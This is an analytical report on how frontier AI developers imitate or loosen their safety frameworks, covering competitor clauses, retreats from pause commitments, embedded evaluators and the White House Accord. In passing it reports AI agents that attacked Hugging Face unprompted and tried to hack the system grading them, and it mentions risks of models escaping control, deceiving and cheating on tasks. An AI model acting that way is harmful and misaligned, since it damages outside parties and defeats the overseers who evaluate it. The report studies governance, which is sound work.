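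Legislation cannot have compelled the first versions of these frameworks. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The code requires its signatories to give regulators a framework. The California law requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies could already expect European rules, which may have made it easier for them to sign the Seoul promise.

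The influence of legislation is clearer in what companies did next. Anthropic issued a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" on 19 December 2025. On 30 December, two days before the California law took effect, xAI reissued its risk management framework under a new name close to the term used in the law. Microsoft reduced how often it reviews its framework and said this was to match "regulatory obligations".

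### What the later companies copied

METR's comparison of the twelve documents shows which elements spread. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of *model weights*, the files a thief would need to run the model. Only nine set capability thresholds, and eight describe conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than catastrophes, so it resembles Anthropic's more in form than in commitments.

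Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The median score was 18%. A framework that matched the best existing framework for each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have tripled their score by copying what rivals had already put in writing.

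The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation had decades to develop its practices. The differences between companies are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI published first and score highest, but among the other companies, publishing early predicts little. Naver and Magic published fourth and fifth but score lower than every company in the February group except Cohere.

Companies tended to copy the parts that describe a process and leave out the parts that would let someone challenge a decision. Ten of the twelve frameworks score at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. Seven score zero on internal audit, and eight score zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that banking and aviation offer good examples of such roles, so companies probably left them out more by choice than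 because they were hard to set up.

These scores measure written promises, so a careless company with a long document would score better than a careful one with a short document. In a small case of decoupling, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a *model card*, the usual report on a model's testing, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study discloses this and publishes the reasoning for each score, so readers can check it.

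### Competitor clauses

A *competitor clause* lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals lack it. Williams and colleagues trace how such clauses entered developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy had only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments first. The October 2024 version went further. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

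In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its written safety commitments allowing it to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires of itself if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

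Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It dropped that line in September 2025, but kept a provision for adjusting security if other public models with similar abilities have weaker security. Stelling and colleagues write that the company's competitor clause first appeared in the September version. They were looking for a rule that weighs a model's added risk against competitors' models, while Williams and colleagues counted any dependence on competitors.

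Williams and colleagues find weaker traces at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a threat would not occur "without this particular model", so Meta's model could in principle fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally capable one.

By mid-April 2025, six months after Anthropic's broader clause, six of the twelve frameworks had some version of the idea. The Anthropic and OpenAI clauses are similar enough to suggest borrowing, since both apply when a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent protection and both promise a public acknowledgement. But all six companies faced stronger competitors at the time, which gave each a reason to write such a clause independently.

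Companies justify the clauses by their effect on the world. Anthropic argued that, if a rival were already creating the danger, the extra risk from its own models would be "small". OpenAI argued that its own safeguards can achieve less when a rival's system is unprotected. None of the frameworks lists competitive disadvantage as a reason, although Williams and colleagues suspect that it matters. Another argument is that customers may leave a developer with costly safeguards for one with none, so keeping the safeguards would move people to the less safe product.

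### How comparing risk with rivals' could raise it

The companies' argument depends on what people who want to misuse a model do when one developer refuses to help them. Suppose 600 people a year each ask one of six chatbots for help with a serious crime, 100 per chatbot. Every chatbot refuses 99 of its 100 users, so six people get help. One developer then removes its safeguards.

If everyone refused by the other five moves to the unprotected chatbot, all 600 get help, so the remaining safeguards achieve nothing and the companies' argument is correct. If nobody moves, 105 people get help, and a second developer that removed its safeguards would add 99 more. If a third of those refused move, 270 people get help, and a second removal raises the number by 66, to 336.

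Each later removal also adds 66 people, but to a larger total, so the relative increase falls from 24% for the second developer to 12% for the sixth. A developer that counts anything under 20% as small would decline to go second but agree to go third. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be minor while the total keeps rising. This resembles strategic complementarity, since each developer that relaxes makes it easier for the next to justify doing the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would prevent complete removal but not a series of smaller steps.

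In the example, everyone knows about the unprotected chatbot. Williams and colleagues point out that in practice some people would not, and others would find it hard to use, particularly if they had to run the model themselves. A criminal may also find two models more useful together than either alone, in which case a second unprotected model increases the danger even from people who already have the first.

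The argument is weaker still for other kinds of harm. Bad medical advice from a chatbot harms that chatbot's users, so the harm grows with the number of users whatever rivals do. If one uncontrolled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

A developer must also establish that the rival's model is as capable as it seems, that the rival's safeguards are as weak as they seem, and that the developer's own change would add little risk. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while it was still working out whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. Rivals are harder to judge because they keep some safeguards confidential, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to believe that its competitors are careless.

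The brief is an argument about incentives and reports no case in which a developer has invoked a clause. It shows how total risk could rise but does not estimate by how much. Its strongest point is that the companies' defence holds only under conditions their frameworks do not explain how to check.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. According to Zhu, it first weakened this promise in October 2024. Under the new version, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and executives could approve temporary measures. Anthropic did not list the change in its changelog. In the May 2025 version, it still promised to pause training if a model became too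 capable for the company's security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unilateral commitment. It separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so the pause itself has a competitor clause.

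An executive told *TIME* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that a company statement cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

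On this account, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because rivals had not accepted a similar constraint, which made the constraint harder to keep, and not because it was copying a rival that had dropped one. The decision was still triggered by rivals' behaviour, and publishing evidence about the dangers of AI would not be enough to reverse it. The account comes from Anthropic, though, and competition is a more sympathetic reason than revenue for dropping a commitment.

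People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and colleagues found support for this in versions from October 2024 onward, but found only the emergency exception in the original. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered the commitments broken and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

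In the revision, Anthropic also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside reviewers for some of them. Stelling and colleagues criticise other companies for weakening their frameworks without explanation, but credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length.

### Counting the changes

Zhu measured how the frameworks changed and how much of that change readers could learn from the companies' own accounts. A *commitment* in this study is any statement that binds a company to a practice, from "we must" to "we may". Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, matching each one in the earlier version to its counterpart in the later version and looking for new ones. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company,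 what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. No single company accounts for this result, since the figure stays between 67% and 78% when any one of them is left out.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully identified by the company |
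|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

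The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments. If these count as changes, weakened, removed and moved commitments make up about 48% of the total. A new commitment can be trivial and does not necessarily make up for a lost one, but the 75% figure covers only existing commitments, so it does not show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker. Zhu also coded any commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

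Companies gave some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. From these explanations, readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes in the eight revisions. The explanations did not mention 30% of the changes at all, and for another 34% they named the general area without making clear what had changed or in which direction.

Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. The later version refers only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In the next version it left this to its own discretion, and it did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

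Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Readers could not fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears when counting only changes that companies didn't mention at all (33% against 30%), so it comes mostly from vague descriptions rather than omissions. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write changelogs may be proudest of what they added.

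Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only person who coded any entries. Claude models assisted with the first pass, after which Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of the rest. Other runs and models then recoded some or all of the entries, and Zhu reviewed the disagreements. Two further Claude models recoded a sample of fifty and agreed closely with Zhu on whether commitments had become weaker. Their agreement on whether the company had announced a change was too low, by the usual standard, to support even tentative conclusions. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure.

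The study includes the framework of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Obvious bias in Anthropic's favour seems unlikely, since its February 2026 revision has one of the highest shares of weakened commitments, but only independent human coders could rule out a subtler bias.

Zhu did not test whether companies weakened commitments because rivals had. Several may have learned separately that their early promises were badly designed. The study does show why rivals and regulators could miss a weakened commitment. California's law requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the European code calls for a changelog, but neither requires the list of every changed commitment that Zhu recommends.

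### Four retreats from pausing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own danger thresholds. Some now made the pledge depend on competitors. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of them answered. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

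The institute campaigns for slower and safer AI development. In its index, it gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and in the conclusion it urges companies to honour the pause as a "genuine and unilateral red line". A reader who thinks unilateral pauses are pointless would grade the same evidence differently. Anyone can check the documents to answer the narrower question of whether the four companies changed their wording, and the studies by Zhu, by Williams and colleagues and by Stelling and colleagues show that all four loosened commitments of some kind.

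One reviewer went further and wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause, and Google DeepMind had made some commitments depend on rivals by September 2025 at the latest. Meta revised its framework six weeks after Anthropic did, replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models that reach its second-highest level of risk. But the revision added 57 new commitments, so Meta had probably started work on it more than six weeks earlier. Google DeepMind also revised its framework that April, and strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened.

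## What AI developers copy in conduct

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and Anthropic and Google offered their own chatbots less than four months later. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026, the heads of three rival companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. The table gives these lags and others, counted from the first company's announcement. OpenAI changed its military policy without announcing it, so that lag is counted from the date of the new text.

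| Conduct | First mover | Follower | Lag | Compared with the first mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | OpenAI, 30 November 2022 | Anthropic, 14 March 2023 | 104 days | Less: access on request |
| | | Google, 21 March 2023 | 111 days | Less: a waiting list in two countries |
| | | Meta, 27 September 2023 | 301 days | Less: American users first |
| | | xAI, 3 November 2023 | 338 days | Less: a small group of American users |
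| Agent that operates a computer | Anthropic, 22 October 2024 | Google, 11 December 2024 | 50 days | Less: a prototype for chosen testers |
| | | OpenAI, 23 January 2025 | 93 days | Mixed: a product for subscribers, but only in a web browser |
| Loosening limits on military use | OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | Anthropic, June 2024 | About 5 months | Less: exceptions for chosen government agencies |
| | | Meta, 4 November 2024 | 299 days | Less: exceptions for American agencies and contractors |
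| | | Google, 4 February 2025 | 391 days | More: dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons |
| Limited release of a model that is strong at hacking | Anthropic, 7 April 2026 | OpenAI, 14 April 2026 | 7 days | Looser: many more vetted users |
| Call for slower development | Anthropic, 12 September 2026 | SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, same day | 1 to 9 hours | Endorsements |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic (promise), 12 September 2026 | OpenAI (agreements), 16 November 2026 | 65 days | Less than either company had promised |

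Without the endorsements, the lags range from a week to 13 months, with a median of 111 days. Followers usually started with less than the leader had offered.

### Products, bans and restricted models

The best evidence that ChatGPT's rivals were reacting to it is that two of them had already built similar models but had not released them. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't open it to the general public. Anthropic has said that it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of hastening a race. Shared technical progress explains why several companies had chatbots by 2022, but not why these two both released one within four months of ChatGPT. Their motives are less clear, because ChatGPT's popularity both showed that the public wanted chatbots and threatened Google's search business.

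Google and OpenAI announced agents that operate a computer, by clicking and typing as a person would, too soon after Anthropic did to have copied its agent from scratch. Nobody designs, trains and tests such a system in 50 days, so both companies must have been working on theirs already. Anthropic's launch may have led them to announce sooner, which would be rival-triggered adoption of a release date, not of a technology.

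On military use, the three followers loosened different rules for different customers over about eight months. The American government wanted to buy AI and each company wanted to sell it, which gave all three a reason that had little to do with OpenAI. Google's announcement cited global competition for leadership in AI. The same dates could have occurred if each company had been responding only to the Pentagon. The lags also don't support the idea that practices spread faster when they involve stopping something. A company can delete a ban in an afternoon, yet Meta and Google took much longer to loosen theirs than Google and Anthropic took to launch chatbots.

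The seven-day lag for limited release is the shortest among the products and policies, and the most misleading, because who came first depends on how the practice is defined. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. A week later OpenAI offered vetted users a version of its own model adapted for cyber defence. But OpenAI had started vetting users for its strongest hacking features in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and in 2019 it had held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Anthropic was first to withhold a whole new model from general sale because of its hacking ability, but it followed OpenAI in checking who customers are before giving them dangerous abilities.

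### Nine hours in September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

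Amodei used *pacing* to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that they had done so. He did not mean a halt to training. Under his plan, each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because competition law makes some of this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

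According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted the essay at 11 a.m. and added "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, though "the details need working through". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also called the proposal for embedded evaluators a "great idea", said that OpenAI would do the same, and added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

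All three executives named Amodei or the essay, so the essay clearly prompted their messages that day. But the companies may well have taken the same position without it, because several events had been pushing all of them that way.

Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, warning of the threat AI poses to humanity. Legislators were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI, 51 days before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. If so, the endorsements were a bid for legitimacy under a threat of coercion that every company faced.

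The idea of pacing was also two months old. In July, employees of the leading developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. The 1,171 signatories, a count that later reached 1,386, included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. So senior people at three of the four companies had already endorsed the core of the essay, and the essay's title borrowed a phrase from the statement. According to the statement, no company had acted alone because each was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped to establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone could now see that everyone else saw the problem.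 After that, a chief executive who endorsed pacing ran less risk of standing alone.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before release. The talks stemmed from an essay Hassabis published in July, which proposed a body like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Anthropic was following Google DeepMind on this point.

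OpenAI had also been moving before the essay. Altman told Fortune on Friday 11 September, the day before the essay, that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, so he is not a clear case of a changed mind, although Berkowitz writes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

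The evidence suggests that the essay determined the timing and wording of the endorsements, while shared circumstances account for most of the agreement. The endorsements also required little of the companies, since none of the three messages committed its company to delaying any training. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made this point the same evening by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had already written that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, a condition that resembles the competitor clauses in written safety frameworks.

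The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence of imitation because it was specific, Anthropic made it first, and Altman said that OpenAI was following. But the idea was already circulating. In late September, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it had spent a couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so its preparations must have begun before Amodei's essay.

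### Evaluators with an employee's access

Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of evaluators who would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how they are trained. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

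OpenAI had been letting outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as a pilot exercise. Giving evaluators access to unreleased models was therefore not new by September. The new arrangement also let evaluators stay, watch training as it happened, and talk to anyone.

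Three days after the pledge, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. A week later, it published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

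| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using rewards; a second study of its monitoring is agreed in outline | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
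| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; unpaid |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential material. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the models the public knows least about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and Transluce can take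 disputes to it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's terms require its staff to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that these conversations matter because employees tell evaluators what they have missed.

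Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later and weaker promise, the White House Accord, without mentioning the pledge of 12 September. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

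OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The first point is weak, because GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had offered a starting standard on 21 September, eight weeks before the agreements. It recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, clear routes for raising concerns, and coverage of three areas: how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment well and monitoring in part, and at least Transluce has a clear route for raising concerns. None of the four pilots focuses on the agents' permissions, and the two with stated lengths end after six weeks and four months.

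Apollo's position shows how a standard can weaken when put into practice. On 29 September it wrote that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access". An evaluator that insists on full access may get none, but if it accepts less, the developer can still cite the evaluation. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions.

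This is partial adoption rather than decoupling. Apollo had argued in September that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Under the agreements, Apollo will examine versions of models saved during training, and METR will search the records of a whole training run. These are real changes, aimed at the failure that had caused alarm. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI chose the questions, the people and the length of stay. The published reports, particularly their lists of what the assessors requested and did not get, should show which view is closer to the truth.

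Anthropic's follow-through is harder to judge from the same accounts. METR published a report in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, which alarmed some researchers. NPR cites the report as an example of what outside evaluators had already achieved, but does not describe what access METR had. The critics have therefore compared OpenAI's conduct with Anthropic's and Altman's promises, not with Anthropic's conduct. If Anthropic's evaluators turn out to work under similar limits, OpenAI will have copied Anthropic's practice quite faithfully, and both companies will have fallen short of what they promised.

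### Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and the White House Accord

Hassabis and Musk endorsed the essay, but neither promised in his message to admit evaluators. Google continued the talks about a standards body. A few days after the essay, Musk proposed that developers test each other's models before release, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have good reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them, and a developer would be handing an unreleased model to its competitors.

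Both companies then accepted a weaker form of outside checking, along with four others. On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, write that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a four-point plan within a self-regulatory framework.

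In the accord, the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no penalties, though it includes a statement that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

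The first version had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

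An auditor of this kind resembles an ISO 14001 auditor, who checks a plant's management system rather than its emissions. Such an auditor can find that a developer's controls work as designed even if the design is poor. An embedded evaluator with real access could test whether the models themselves are safe. OpenAI's description of its November agreements as fulfilling the accord blurs this difference in the company's favour, because the pilots look generous compared with an audit but modest compared with the September pledge.

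The accord also makes later imitation harder to detect. Because they share a deadline, all six companies will probably hire auditors within a few weeks of each other in December, much as seven companies published safety frameworks within 15 days around the Paris summit. The government was already coordinating the companies before the accord. In August the White House secured agreement to a voluntary scheme for government review of frontier models, and Fortune (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the terms. If companies now change how they test models, outsiders may not know which changes the government asked for.

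### Recruits as messengers

Amodei attributes the spread of safety practices between developers partly to recruiting. In his second essay on pacing, quoted at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

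This is rival-triggered adoption of a safety practice. Anthropic's conduct makes the same conduct more valuable to a rival that is losing researchers without it. The usual difficulty is that the people a safety practice protects are seldom the ones paying for it, but here the researchers care about the practice and are expensive to lose. The account is plausible, but it comes from the person who runs the scheme and benefits if people believe in it, and the quoted passages of the essay contain no example of a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic know it values safety as a reason for joining and may mention it to fit in, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

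Anthropic could test the claim by listing its practices, recording which ones recruits mentioned to which companies, and checking whether those companies adopted the practices they heard about sooner than they adopted others. The mechanism also predicts that rivals will copy whatever recruits can see, so they should be more likely to copy a public pledge than the detailed terms of access.

In the same essay, Amodei asks for laws with at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Asking the government to require embedded evaluators suggests that he doesn't expect recruits and good examples to be enough. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the whole strategy, which is that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to lead by example,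 and this pushes its rivals to race as well.

### Practices that nobody copied

The table starts from practices that at least one rival adopted, because people remember and write about those. This selection makes imitation look faster than it is. Suppose that leading developers started ten practices, that a rival copied five of them after an average of 100 days, and that nobody had copied the other five after 1,000 days. Counting only the copied practices gives 5 adoptions in 500 days of waiting, a hazard rate of 1% a day. Counting all ten gives 5 adoptions in 5,500 days, or about 0.09% a day, one-eleventh of that rate.

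Nobody has kept a list of the practices that other developers did not copy, so their number is unknown, and a table of lags leaves them out. One possible example comes from the military row. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, insisting on bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government cut the company off, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. OpenAI said that its agreement protected similar limits, but it accepted the broad wording that Anthropic had rejected.

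With only six kinds of conduct and a handful of companies, one more case could also move the median by months. Dating Google's chatbot from its announcement on 6 February 2023 instead of its opening to the public would cut that lag from 111 days to 68. Counting the February 2026 vetting programme as the start of limited release would swap the leader and the follower. To estimate speed properly, researchers would have to record each new practice when a developer starts it, define in advance what counts as copying, and keep tracking practices that don't seem to be spreading.

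## Whether the estimates carry over to AI

Many people who study AI development fear that one leading developer's lapse in safety will soon become every developer's practice. The evidence on ordinary firms supports that fear only if an argument with five premises holds:

1. Firms respond causally to their rivals' adoption of a practice.
2. The response is strong enough for one leader to move an industry.
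3. Frontier developers respond as the firms in the studies do.
4. Developers copy unsafe practices faster than safety practices.
5. So one leader's lapse spreads before a safeguard can.

### How far one firm moves the others

Randomised experiments give the strongest support for the first premise, that firms copy one another. In the Italian experiment, news about competitors made firms more likely to plan to use robots. Firms may not carry out such plans, but studies of what firms actually did also find copying, in corporate borrowing and in social responsibility, though their designs isolate cause and effect less well. The premise holds for some practices but fails for others, such as dividends, so we can't assume it holds for a new practice like shortening safety tests.

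Whether the second premise holds depends on what counts as moving an industry. Suppose a leader moves a six-firm industry if its adoption makes each of the other five at least 50 percentage points more likely to adopt. By the formulas derived for the parcel carriers, the reaction slope must then be at least 0.83 if all firms have equal influence, or 0.67 if the leader accounts for half the weight each rival puts on other firms' adoption. The estimates for borrowing run from 0.20 to 0.73, and the Italian estimate for robots is 0.704, with a wide margin of error. Only the highest of these estimates are large enough, and they require a leader with that much influence.

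That may be the wrong bar for dangerous technology. If a second careless developer roughly doubles the chance of a catastrophe, the first firm to imitate adds much of the risk. Even so, with a slope of 0.20 and equal influence among firms, one firm's adoption leads to only about 0.24 extra adoptions among the other five. The second premise is possible, but the evidence does not establish it.

### From buying a tool to building one

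In the Italian and European experiments, more than 6,000 firms answered questions about technology that a firm can usually buy ready-made. The few frontier AI developers decide how to build the technology, including how long to test a model and how closely to monitor it. Even a precise average over thousands of firms is a poor guide to what one chief executive will do next, because individual firms can vary widely. The payoffs also differ, since a robot that fails costs its owner money, whereas a catastrophe at one AI developer could destroy its rivals too. Developers therefore share an interest in restraint that the surveys could not measure.

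Market concentration increases the effect of one firm's adoption on each rival. If the slope is 0.704 and all firms have equal influence, one adopter raises every other firm's chance of adopting by about 2 percentage points in an industry of 100 firms and by 32 points in an industry of six. But concentration may also reduce the pressure to race. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed, and a smaller share on safety, as more firms enter.

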